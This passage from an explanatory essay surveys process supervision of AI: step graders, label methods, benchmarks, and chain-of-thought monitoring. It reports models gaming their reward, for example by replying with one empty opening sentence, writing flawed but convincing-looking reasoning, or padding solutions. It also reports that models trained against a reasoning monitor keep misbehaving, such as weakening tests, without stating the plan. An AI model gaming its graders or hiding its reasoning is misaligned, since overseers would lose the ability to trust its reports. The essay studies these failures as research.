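Move 37 is a hard case for this argument. The experts only had to evaluate a move that AlphaGo had already found, with the whole board in view. They failed because judging a Go move means working out how the game will continue, which is most of what it takes to play well. The multiplication is easy to check because its correctness doesn't depend on what happens later. Reviewers of research ideas, like the Go experts, had to judge something that did depend on what happened later.

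A deliberately misleading plan is even harder to judge, because the rater has to find one bad step among hundreds, while the agent only has to make that step look ordinary. Developers can give raters AI critics to help find it, but the critics may miss it too.

With more time, raters might have approved Move 37, since Fan Hui changed his mind about it. But he also knew that the move came from a program that had beaten him five games to none. Raters who have often seen strange steps succeed may start approving them because of the AI's reputation, and their approval then stops filtering out exploits.

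### Work that managers can't supervise

Organizations had this problem long before AI. William Ouchi, a management scholar, examined it in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979). He argued that managers can supervise behavior only if they know how the work produces its results, and can supervise output only if they can measure it. His examples cover the four combinations:

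| | Managers can measure the output | Managers can't measure the output well |
|---|---|---|
| **They know how the work produces results** | Supervise either one (the Apollo moon program) | Supervise behavior (a tin can plant) |
| **They don't know how** | Supervise output (a women's boutique) | Neither works (a research laboratory) |

The owner of a boutique may not know what makes a good salesperson, but can count sales. Similarly, AlphaGo's developers could not have said which moves were good, but could count wins. In grade-school arithmetic, raters can judge both the steps and the answers, which is one reason process and outcome supervision performed so similarly there.

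Raters may be unable to judge either the steps or the result of superhuman work. For example, an AI system might propose a policy for the next 50 years using reasoning that no economist can follow.

Ouchi's answer for the research laboratory was a "clan", which selects its members carefully and socializes them for years, until they want what the organization wants and need little supervision. The equivalent for AI would be a system whose goals developers trust. But a scheming system would act as if it had those goals, and step rewards were meant to help when developers can't be sure of a system's goals. The alternative is to make the steps understandable or the results measurable.

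### Breaking the work into parts

One way to make steps understandable is to split long tasks into short subtasks, as Ought proposed. OpenAI tried this on summarizing books, which takes people many hours. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained a model to summarize short sections of a book, then to summarize the summaries, until one remained. Raters compared each summary with the text it summarized, so they could supervise the training without having read the book. The summaries of whole books were sensible, but only about 5% matched the average quality of summaries written by people.

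The split hides whatever connects the parts, as it did with the 40 commands that moved the shop's database. A clue in chapter 3 may matter only because of chapter 30, so a rater has to predict the rest of the book to judge the summary of chapter 3 well.

Move 37 would also be hard to divide into parts that raters could judge separately. Go players often analyze a board as several local fights, but *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* describes the stone as influencing the center and the north of the board as well as the side where it was played. A rater judging one region at a time would see little value in the move in any of them. And if the system divides the work, it chooses which questions the raters can ask.

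### Teaching raters the system's concepts

Another approach is to teach raters what the system knows. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess entirely by playing against itself.

The researchers looked for concepts in AlphaZero's internal activations, the numbers its network computes for each position. A concept was a direction in those numbers that separated the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from the ones it rejected. They kept only concepts that human games did not already explain well and that were teachable, meaning that a weaker version of the network could study example positions and then choose AlphaZero's moves in new ones.

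Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated the concepts. They studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for other examples, then took a test on new positions. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Each player was tested on only about a dozen positions, so the smallest gain amounts to about one more correct answer. There was also no comparison group, so some of the improvement could come from practice.

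The result suggests that experts can learn to understand some steps that look wrong at first. But the pupils were among the best players in history, and the filter had removed concepts that were hard to teach.

The scoring is a bigger obstacle to using this for oversight. A grandmaster's answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. That is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero's wins show that its judgment is good. If the hospital agent taught its raters the same way, they would learn to see early blood tests as valuable and approve of them more, whether the tests helped patients or only stopped the clock.

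### Checking every inference by machine

In mathematics, a computer can check steps that nobody understands. People or AI systems can write a proof as code in the programming language Lean, and a program then checks that each inference follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier results. If one line establishes that *n* is even and the next concludes that *n*² is divisible by 4, the program checks that the conclusion follows, regardless of how the proof uses it later.

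Lean checks whether each step is correct without needing a forecast, however long or strange the proof is. This check doesn't measure progress. A system could derive true statements about *n* for a year without getting closer to its theorem, and Lean would accept every line. Choosing which intermediate result to try first is still a forecast, as it is in any research project. A bad choice wastes computing time but can't produce a false theorem, because the proof counts only if it ends in the statement the system set out to prove.

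The remaining weak point is the formal statement. Suppose a slip in a definition makes a theorem assume that a number is both greater than 3 and less than 2. No such number exists, so any conclusion about it follows, and Lean accepts the proof. A system that writes the formal statements and earns reward for verified proofs could learn to exploit such slips.

People therefore still have to read the statements and definitions, but these are much shorter than the proofs. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results with a Lean proof of each, 249 pages in total, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). Most other work has no equivalent of a theorem statement; for example, nobody can state in Lean what it means for a policy to be good for a country.

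### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In a much larger release on October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, and that most results took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. Only about 42% of the main results had a formal proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

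OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the withdrawn manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs. That is what one would expect if formal checking works, but the three withdrawals count as only one case because they all resulted from the same sign error.

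Readers have to judge the steps of the unformalized results themselves, and some can't. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favorite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away as a journal editor. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. An expert can easily spend more than three hours on one difficult paper, so evaluating these results may take more effort than generating them did.

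Even when a result has a Lean proof, the steps that people read may be unchecked. In September, OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, with a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the two don't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is probably true, but a mathematician who studies the paper to learn the method is reading steps that no machine has checked.

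OpenAI claims to have proved that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists mathematically. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it.

The release contains little about how the model chose its directions. OpenAI included shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 families. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Anyone learning to predict whether an approach will work would need those failures, since every step of a failed attempt may be valid.

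## Step labels generated from final answers

Expert time is scarce even when experts can follow every step, and OpenAI's step grader needed 800,000 human labels. When a problem has a known answer, a program can check a final answer at almost no cost. Many developers therefore label the steps by working backward from the final answer. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual method.

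### Completing the solution from each step

Wang, Li and colleagues define the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". To measure it, a model called the completer starts from the step and finishes the solution N times. A program compares each final answer with the known one and turns the result into a label in one of two ways:

hard label = 1 if at least one of the N completions reaches the right answer, otherwise 0

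soft label = (number of completions that reach the right answer) / N

Wang, Li and colleagues used eight completions. If three of the eight reach the right answer, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375. They trained their step grader on hard labels for about 440,000 solutions, without any human step labels, and found little difference when they trained on soft labels instead.

Math-Shepherd compared its labels with hand-made labels for 160 steps from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The hard label, which marks a step as good if at least one completion from it reaches the correct answer, matched the hand-made label 86% of the time with four completions per step. Agreement fell with more completions, which the paper attributes to wrong steps being labeled good. For example, if the completer recovers from a wrong step in 10% of its attempts, the chance that the step is labeled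 good is 34% with four completions and 57% with eight.

### Why the labels measure value

The soft label estimates how likely the completer is to finish the task successfully after the step. *SCAN* (2025) notes that a grader trained on completion labels of any kind learns to predict the completer's success, which can be very different from judging whether the step is correct.

For example, a problem might ask how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are not divisible by 2, 5 or 7. A solution can begin by counting 500 multiples of 2, 200 of 5 and 142 of 7, then correct for numbers counted more than once, such as 10, to arrive at 343. Another attempt might round 1,000/7 up and begin with 143 multiples of 7. A weak completer always forgets to correct for the double counting, while a strong one always remembers and often repeats the division and notices the rounding error.

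| First step | Correct? | Weak completer | Strong completer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "142 multiples of 7" | Yes | 0 of 8 right: hard 0, soft 0 | 8 of 8 right: hard 1, soft 1 |
| "143 multiples of 7" | No | 0 of 8 right: hard 0, soft 0 | 5 of 8 right: hard 1, soft 0.625 |

A weak completer can give a correct step the worst possible label, and a strong completer can give a wrong step a good one. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) explains that both errors occur because the label depends on what the completer does after the step. A better completer fails less often after correct steps, but it also repairs more wrong ones.

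Wang, Li and colleagues found that larger completers produced better labels on GSM8K, and that a completer's labels were much worse if it hadn't been trained on the questions it was labeling. The method therefore works best on problems the completer can already solve.

Labels based on eight completions are also noisy. A step with a true success rate of 50% will get a soft label of 0.25 or lower, or 0.75 or higher, about 29% of the time. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) therefore trains its grader on the count, such as three successes in eight attempts, instead of treating 0.375 as the true rate. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that positive labels are least reliable when only a few completions support them. Such corrections improve the estimate of a step's value, but even the exact value would not show whether the step was correct.

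*AgentPRM* (2025) applies the same idea to tool-using agents, training a grader to predict Q, the expected chance of success after an action. Q suits agents better than correctness in one respect, since many of their actions are neither right nor wrong. But Q also credits any step that helps the completer exploit a loophole in the final check. In the MONA loan experiment, a frozen model acted as a completer and passed credit back to hidden hints in this way.

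### Step scores without step labels

Completions are expensive. A ten-step solution with eight completions per step requires 80 further solutions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) do without them in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*. They train an outcome reward model on whole solutions, each marked only as right or wrong, and require its score to have a particular form:

score(solution) = β × log [π(solution) / π_ref(solution)]

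Here π(solution) is the probability that the model being trained would write the solution, π_ref(solution) is the same probability for a fixed reference model, and β is a positive number that sets the scale. Training makes correct solutions more probable and wrong ones less probable, relative to the reference model.

A language model writes a solution piece by piece, so the probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, which gives every step a score of its own:

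score(step t) = β × log [π(step t | earlier steps) / π_ref(step t | earlier steps)]

Yuan and colleagues set β to 0.05. If the trained model gives a step a probability of 0.30 and the reference model gives it 0.20, the step scores 0.05 × log 1.5, or about +0.02. If the trained model gives it 0.10 instead, the step scores about −0.035. They call the result an implicit PRM because they trained it without step labels.

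They also prove what the running total of these scores means. After any step,

running total = β × log (average of e^(score of the finished solution / β))

where the average covers all the ways the reference model might finish the solution. This total always lies between the average final score, which corresponds to the soft label, and the highest one, which corresponds to the hard label. If half of the possible endings would score 1 and the other half 0, the average is 0.5 and the highest is 1. The running total is 0.62 with β = 1 and 0.93 with β = 0.1. Yuan and colleagues argue that soft labels tend to underestimate a step and hard labels to overestimate it, so a number in between may be more accurate. But the average is over the reward model's own scores, so it inherits any mistakes the model makes about finished solutions.

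To test the method, they had reward models choose among up to 64 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. Their best version chose a right answer 50.4% of the time on average, compared with 47.8% for their reconstruction of Math-Shepherd. Another version reached 48.4% with about 1/39 of the computing that Math-Shepherd needed. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes PRIME, a further development that keeps updating such a reward model on new solutions from the system being trained.

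Training the implicit PRM further on Math-Shepherd's step labels didn't help. Average accuracy went from 49.3% to 49.2%. Yuan and colleagues warn against concluding that step labels are useless, because these labels were noisy and a different training method might have worked better. The labels also came from final answers, which the model had already been trained on, so they may have added little information.

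### Right answers reached through wrong steps

Choosing among finished solutions tests whether a grader can recognize a right answer, so a grader can miss every wrong step and still get full credit if the solution it picks has the right answer. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), of Alibaba's Qwen team, built *ProcessBench* to test whether graders can find the mistakes. It contains 3,400 solutions that 12 open models wrote for problems from four collections. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the earliest error in each solution or judged it error-free.

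The experts only had to check the solutions, but they hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem themselves, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Even so, the researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions being checked, mostly because fewer than three of up to five experts agreed on the first error. So people who label steps in hard mathematics also benefit from knowing the answer, although these experts still judged each step by its reasoning.

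Many of the solutions with right answers contained a wrong step, and the share rose with difficulty:

| Collection | Level | Right-answer solutions with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 3.5% |
| MATH | Competition | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 51.8% |

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and stronger ones may make fewer such mistakes on the same problems. But *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) also reports that models often reach right answers to Olympiad problems through flawed reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts such solutions by type of error. In 175 of them, the model gave an answer it seemed to recall, without valid reasoning. In 232, it used an operation without checking that its conditions held, and in 213 it relied on an unverified assumption.

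Completion labels can't distinguish a sound argument from a lucky guess or a recalled answer. A completion counts as a success if its final answer is correct, so all three count equally in favor of the step being labeled.

### Completions, AI judges and people

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), also from the Qwen team, compares three sources of step labels. The researchers trained copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from completions, from an AI judge that read each step, or from the people who labeled OpenAI's PRM800K. They measured how often each grader chose a right answer from eight solutions and how well it located errors in ProcessBench. The ProcessBench score combines accuracy on flawed solutions, where the grader must find the exact first error, with accuracy on flawless ones.

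| Source of labels | Training samples | Right answers chosen | ProcessBench, GSM8K | ProcessBench, Omni-MATH | ProcessBench, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Completions (new data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| AI judge (same new data) | 860,000 | 65.3% | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

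With the new data, the completion-trained grader was the best at choosing right answers but was worse at locating errors than the graders trained by the AI judge or by people. Zhang and colleagues explain that a grader loses a point in the choosing test if it rejects a right answer because of a wrong step, but not if it tolerates the step. The differences in that test were small, though, and a majority vote among the eight answers did better than all four graders, at 66.2%.

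The human labels have an advantage in this comparison. PRM800K's labelers and ProcessBench's experts both looked for the first error, so the human-trained grader learned almost exactly the task in the test. That advantage can't explain why the AI judge beat completions on identical solutions.

The difference is largest for solutions with a right answer and a wrong step. ProcessBench contains 259 of these from Omni-MATH. The grader trained on Math-Shepherd's data found the error in 1.2% of them, and the grader trained on human labels found it in 28.2%. Two graders trained with the implicit method found it in about 20%, although other differences in their training may account for part of this result.

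Zhang and colleagues also looked at which step received the lowest score, since a product of step scores depends heavily on it. With four open step graders, including Math-Shepherd and the two implicit ones, the lowest score fell on the last step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the final answer, so these graders were largely judging the answer. Completion-trained graders also chose better when the researchers used only the last score. That score already reflects the whole solution, so multiplying in the earlier scores counts the same evidence repeatedly.

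#### Filtering with an AI judge

The researchers then combined the two automatic methods. They kept a solution for training only if the AI judge and the completions agreed on where the first error was, which left about 40% of the 860,000 samples. A grader trained on these located errors much better than one trained on all the completion labels, and about as well as one trained on all the AI judge's labels.

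Hard labels worked much better than soft ones after filtering. Zhang and colleagues suggest that soft labels blur the distinction between right and wrong steps, because a correct step gets less than 1 whenever some completions fail. The most lenient cutoff, which marks a step wrong only if all eight completions fail, worked best.

Their final graders were trained on filtered labels. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 73.5 on ProcessBench, and the 72-billion-parameter version averaged 78.3. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9 when simply asked to find the first error.

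Newer work hasn't removed the need for labels from a person or model that reads the steps. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) improved on a conventionally supervised PRM by 9.2% on ProcessBench, but Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter grader, trained on a much larger set of step labels, still had the best overall result. A grader trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels scored very low.

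### When final answers may be enough

The strongest evidence that the source of the labels matters little comes from the outcome reward model of Uesato and colleagues. It was trained on labels based on final answers, yet its predictions matched human step labels on 85% of steps and final-answer labels on 77%. If this held everywhere, developers could train a model on final answers and use it to judge steps without collecting human step labels.

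Part of the gap between 85% and 77% arises because outcome labels mark every step of a failed solution as wrong, including the correct steps before the first mistake. A model that has read only those correct steps can't detect the later mistake, so it rates them as correct, which agrees with the human labels and contradicts the outcome labels. But Uesato and colleagues got similar results when they looked only at final steps, where there are no later steps to predict. This suggests that the model had probably also learned to check the reasoning.

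The sample was small, with 913 steps from 162 solutions. The outcome-trained and step-trained graders also produced similar results partly because they weren't independent. The researchers had too few human labels to train the step grader from scratch, so they started from the outcome-trained one.

Uesato and colleagues cautioned that their finding may depend on wrong steps rarely leading to right answers. ProcessBench shows that this condition nearly holds for GSM8K, where 3.5% of right answers rest on a wrong step, but fails for Omni-MATH, where about half do. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues' best completion-trained grader scored higher than the human-trained one on GSM8K (74.0 to 68.2) but lower on Omni-MATH (19.8 to 44.3). Outside mathematics, where deceiving a user can improve the measured result, the condition may fail even on easy tasks.

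Agreement on 85% of steps also doesn't make a grader good at finding errors. GSM8K solutions usually have about five steps, and if the grader's mistakes are independent, it labels all five correctly less than half the time. Zhang and colleagues tested a 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model on ProcessBench by giving it the first step of each solution, then the first two, and so on. It averaged 38.9, better than several graders built for judging steps, but it scored only 43.5 on GSM8K and 27.4 on Omni-MATH.

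*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a grader label every paragraph of a solution before judging the final answer, but rewards it only for that final verdict. The paragraph labels are useful to the extent that careful checking helps the grader reach the right verdict. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses outcomes to learn which step to blame for a failure. Its labels are meant to measure correctness rather than value, and it treats everything after the first error as wrong. If final answers supply the training labels, both methods have trouble with a right answer that rests on a wrong step, because the outcome gives the grader no reason to flag the step.

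Most of these methods therefore spread outcome supervision over steps. Hard and soft completion labels reward a step for its effect on the final answer under a particular completer. Implicit process rewards do the same more directly, since the step scores add up to the outcome score. A grader trained on final answers may learn to check reasoning if that is the easiest way to predict whether the answer is correct, but its training does not require this when lucky or dishonest steps also lead to correct answers. Labels from people or an AI judge are process supervision to the extent that the labeler assesses the step itself. The filtered labels combine both kinds of supervision, because an AI judge assesses the steps, and outcomes determine which of its assessments the grader learns from.

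## What models learn when an AI step grader is the reward

ProcessBench tests a grader on solutions that were not written to score well with it. When the grader's score becomes the reward, training changes the model's writing in whatever way raises the score, and the grader soon has to judge text unlike anything in its training data. What the model learns depends on what the score measures and on how developers combine the scores for separate steps.

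### High rewards, wrong answers

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high school mathematics competition. The only reward was a PRM's score, with no check of the final answer. They ran the experiment with two PRMs.

One grader used as a reward was the 7-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues at Qwen had trained to find the first error in a solution. Each solution's reward was the lowest score the grader gave any of its steps. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training updates, while accuracy fell to 0%. The model being trained had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" and then stop. The grader measured correctness but not progress. That sentence contains no mistake, and adding more steps could lower the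 reward but never raise it. In a separate test, removing the question from the grader's input lowered its scores by only 0.07 on average, which suggests that they depend little on what the problem asks.

The other grader, from the company Skywork, estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, and the reward was its score for the last step. This reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. An empty sentence would not have earned a high score from this grader, because it gives no sign of success. Instead, the model learned to write elaborate, flawed reasoning that looked like a successful solution. It raised the grader's estimate without solving the problem, like the debugging agent that hid an error message.

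To find out how much of the gain came from style, the researchers had the trained model solve problems from the 2025 competition, then reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. The untrained model's solutions scored 0.246 on average, the trained model's 0.641, and the reworded ones 0.472. Rewording therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The rest may not come from better mathematics either, since accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero. The comparison doesn't include reworded solutions from the untrained model. But when the researchers reworded ordinary solutions for a larger Skywork grader, its scores fell by only 0.02 on average, so a general penalty for reworded text probably explains little of the drop.

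They also found that added text can raise some graders' scores for a flawed solution without improving its reasoning.

The training experiment was a severe test. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so an accuracy of 3–4% means about one problem. Tiwari and colleagues don't report how many the model could solve before training, but it was probably close to none. A model that can't solve its training problems can raise its reward almost only by tricking the grader, so training could reinforce little else. Both graders and the model were also small and openly available. The experiment shows how these graders fail, but training a stronger model on easier problems might fail later or less completely.

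### How the scores add up

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) tried more favorable conditions in *Stop Summation*, using about 8,000 problems from the MATH collection and a grader trained on the human labels in PRM800K. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model in the ordinary way, crediting each step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. Training collapsed at update 25, and by update 80 the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training.

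One solution from their training data shows why. It has three steps of general thinking followed by six steps of calculation, four of which are wrong.

| Step | Grader's score | Credit when scores are summed | Credit under the minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2. Thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3. Thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4. Calculation, correct | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
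| 5. Calculation, wrong | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6. Calculation, correct | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7. Calculation, wrong | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8. Calculation, wrong | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9. Calculation, wrong | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

When step scores are summed, the thinking steps' own scores are high enough to keep their totals positive, while every calculation step gets negative credit, even if it is correct. The model learns to discuss a problem without trying to solve it.

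Cheng and colleagues instead treat a solution as only as good as its worst step:

credit for step t = the lowest score from step t onward, if t is not after the worst step; otherwise 0

They train with a smoothed version, which produced the last column of the table. All nine steps become less likely, with the largest drop at the first wrong step.

Training with the minimum rule was stable for more than 200 updates. At about update 270, the number of correct answers dropped sharply while the grader's reward kept rising. This happened in every run that used only the step grader. The model had started to give empty replies, or irrelevant ones such as "Thank you." The grader scores a solution's steps in order, without information about whether more steps follow, so it doesn't penalize a reply for stopping too early.

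*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* describes similar failures. A model trained with a conventional PRM learned to give empty or nonsensical answers that the PRM scored highly. With the paper's own grader, which learns without step labels, the model failed much later, by writing a single step and stopping. The trivial failures disappeared when the researchers used the conventional procedure to train a grader on labels that followed the unsupervised grader's pattern. This suggests that the labels caused the failures, not the training procedure.

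*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports that some models learn to add many correct but unnecessary steps, while others learn to write very few. Summing positive step scores rewards extra steps, while taking the minimum score or the product of step probabilities rewards stopping early.

### Adding answer checks

Cheng and colleagues also rewarded the model for right answers on a random tenth of the problems, about 800. The table shows average accuracy across the five benchmarks.

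| Starting model | Before training | Step grader only | Answer checks only, all problems | Step grader, plus answer checks on a tenth of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

(The paper prints 49.3% for the step grader alone with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the five scores behind it average 48.3%.)

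The combination did best with all three models. Runs that used the step grader matched the accuracy of training on answers alone with only about 30% as many updates. The largest gain was 5.0 points, but 4.5 of those came from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The researchers report results for the best version saved during each run, so the results for the step grader alone come from before the model began to exploit it.

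Including a few problems with known answers probably helps because an empty reply gets no reward on them. But answer checks can also be exploited. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in the combined reward, the model began to write long, repetitive replies that still ended in the right answer. The answer checker accepted them, and training collapsed within five updates. Marking repetitive replies as wrong helped little because the model produced forms of repetition that the detector missed.

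Other methods tie the two rewards together more closely. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) rewards a right answer only if every step passes a check. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* lists a programming method in which the reward for reasoning depends on what happens when the code runs. An empty reply gets no reward under either design. Tying the rewards together is the most reliable way so far to stop a model from exploiting its step grader, but it brings back some of the outcome optimization that step grading was meant to replace. The reward for an early step now depends on the final result, which MONA was designed to prevent.

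### Why DeepSeek didn't use step graders

The Chinese company DeepSeek chose not to use PRMs when it trained R1, one of the first openly released reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives several reasons. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and hard to tell whether a step is correct. Human labeling doesn't scale, and labels from models may not be good enough. According to the paper, a learned PRM also inevitably leads to reward hacking, and repeatedly retraining it would take computing power and complicate training.

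DeepSeek tried PRMs and found them good at choosing among finished answers, but in large-scale training their benefits were small compared with the extra computation they required. The paper gives no figures for these trials, and adds that DeepSeek's failures don't prove the method can't work.

For mathematics, programming and logic problems, DeepSeek based rewards on rules that checked the answer and its format. With these rewards alone, an early version called R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME. That model was far larger than the one Tiwari and colleagues trained, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they show that good reasoning can develop without step rewards.

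DeepSeek also rejected learned graders of final answers for these tasks, because a model can exploit either kind of grader. It therefore objects more to learned rewards in general than to rating steps. For tasks where no rule could check the answer, such as ordinary conversation, DeepSeek used learned graders. It limited them to the last 400 of 1,700 updates in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training could lead to reward hacking. Most of the agent and research steps in earlier sections belong to tasks whose answers no rule can check, so DeepSeek's solution of using rules doesn't carry over to them.

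### What stress tests can certify

Developers can look for a grader's weaknesses before using it in training. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, take a correct solution to a grade-school problem and edit it so that the answer becomes wrong. The edit counts as an exploit if it raises the grader's score. They use five kinds of edit, such as adding confident verification steps, at five sizes each, and their search keeps the most successful edit it finds for each of the 25 combinations.

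In a run on 120 solutions, they found 44 exploits against the same Qwen grader when a solution's score was the average of its step scores, and only one when it was the minimum. Padding caused the difference. Adding *m* steps to a solution with *k* steps changes its average by

m / (k + m) × (average score of the added steps − average score of the original steps)

Suppose four steps score 0.95 and a wrong one scores 0.10, for an average of 0.78. Adding five steps that score 0.98 raises the average to 0.88 but leaves the minimum at 0.10. On harder problems, Shihab and Afrin still found 19 exploits against minimum scoring, but the largest raised the score by only 0.020, compared with 0.232 for averaging. With a different grader, from RLHFlow, no exploit raised the score by more than 0.005 under either rule.

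They then retrained the Qwen grader on the exploits and attacked it again on problems it had not seen. The number of problems with an exploit fell from 8 of 54 to between 2 and 4. The worst remaining exploit raised the score by about 0.2, down from 0.33. Retraining on exploits found by random search worked just as well.

It is tempting to conclude that a grader is 96% safe if its developers have found and repaired the weaknesses in 96% of the cells. Shihab and Afrin prove that this doesn't follow. The share of repaired cells limits the average weakness:

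average severity ≤ ρ × ε + (1 − ρ) × U

ρ is the share of cells repaired, ε is the worst severity left in the repaired cells, and U is the worst severity in the others. In a simulated grid of 576 cells with severities between 0 and 1, repairing 96% of them left a worst severity of 0.62. With ε at 0.02, the average severity is at most 0.04. But reinforcement learning tends to find whatever earns the most reward rather than picking cells at random, so the average is a poor guide to what will happen in training.

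A limit on the worst case requires more information:

worst severity ≤ ε + L × r

L is how quickly severity can change between similar attacks, r is the largest distance between any possible attack and the nearest one tested, and ε is now the worst severity among the tested attacks. Shihab and Afrin acknowledge that a grid of 25 cells doesn't cover the possible texts a model could write. This gap matters because the grader that had only one exploit under minimum scoring is the same one that Tiwari and colleagues found gave a perfect reward to a single opening sentence. None of the five kinds of edit tests for this, since none replaces a whole solution with its first line.

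### Grading private reasoning

The long working R1 writes before each answer is a chain of thought, which users may never see. Most of a reasoning model's steps are in its chain of thought, so that is the obvious place to use a step grader. People can also look there for signs of misbehavior. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring a model's actions and outputs alone.

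Rewarding a model for its reasoning can make that reasoning useless for detecting misbehavior. Suppose a programming agent writes in its chain of thought that it will weaken a test to make its code pass, and a grader gives that step a low score. The agent can avoid the penalty by fixing the code, or by weakening the test without writing down its plan. The grader scores both the same, and the second may take less work. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model trained to satisfy a monitor of its reasoning can keep misbehaving while its reasoning stops revealing it.

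Reasoning may become less informative even when no one deliberately grades it. *Monitoring Monitorability*, from OpenAI, lists other possible causes, including rewards for brevity, accidental pressure from other stages of training, and future model designs that don't write out their reasoning.

OpenAI's stated policy is to avoid grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning, but it has sometimes graded them by accident. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability in the affected models, though it can't rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI expects that enough grading pressure would make the reasoning less useful to monitors. Staff at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reviewed an early draft. Their *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during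 RL"* reports that OpenAI changed the post to address their most important criticisms.

When DeepSeek trained R1, it showed the helpfulness grader only the final summary of each reply, to limit the grader's effect on the reasoning. But the safety grader also read the reasoning, and another reward measured how much of the reasoning was in the right language. The safety grader could therefore teach the model to leave unsafe ideas out of its reasoning whether or not they still influenced its answers.

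### What is left to grade

If the chain of thought is off limits, a step grader can still score the model's actions and what it presents to others, such as tool calls, file changes, messages and the written solution. For agents, these include most of the steps that can cause harm. For example, a grader can check whether a command deletes the only copy of a database without reading the agent's reasoning.

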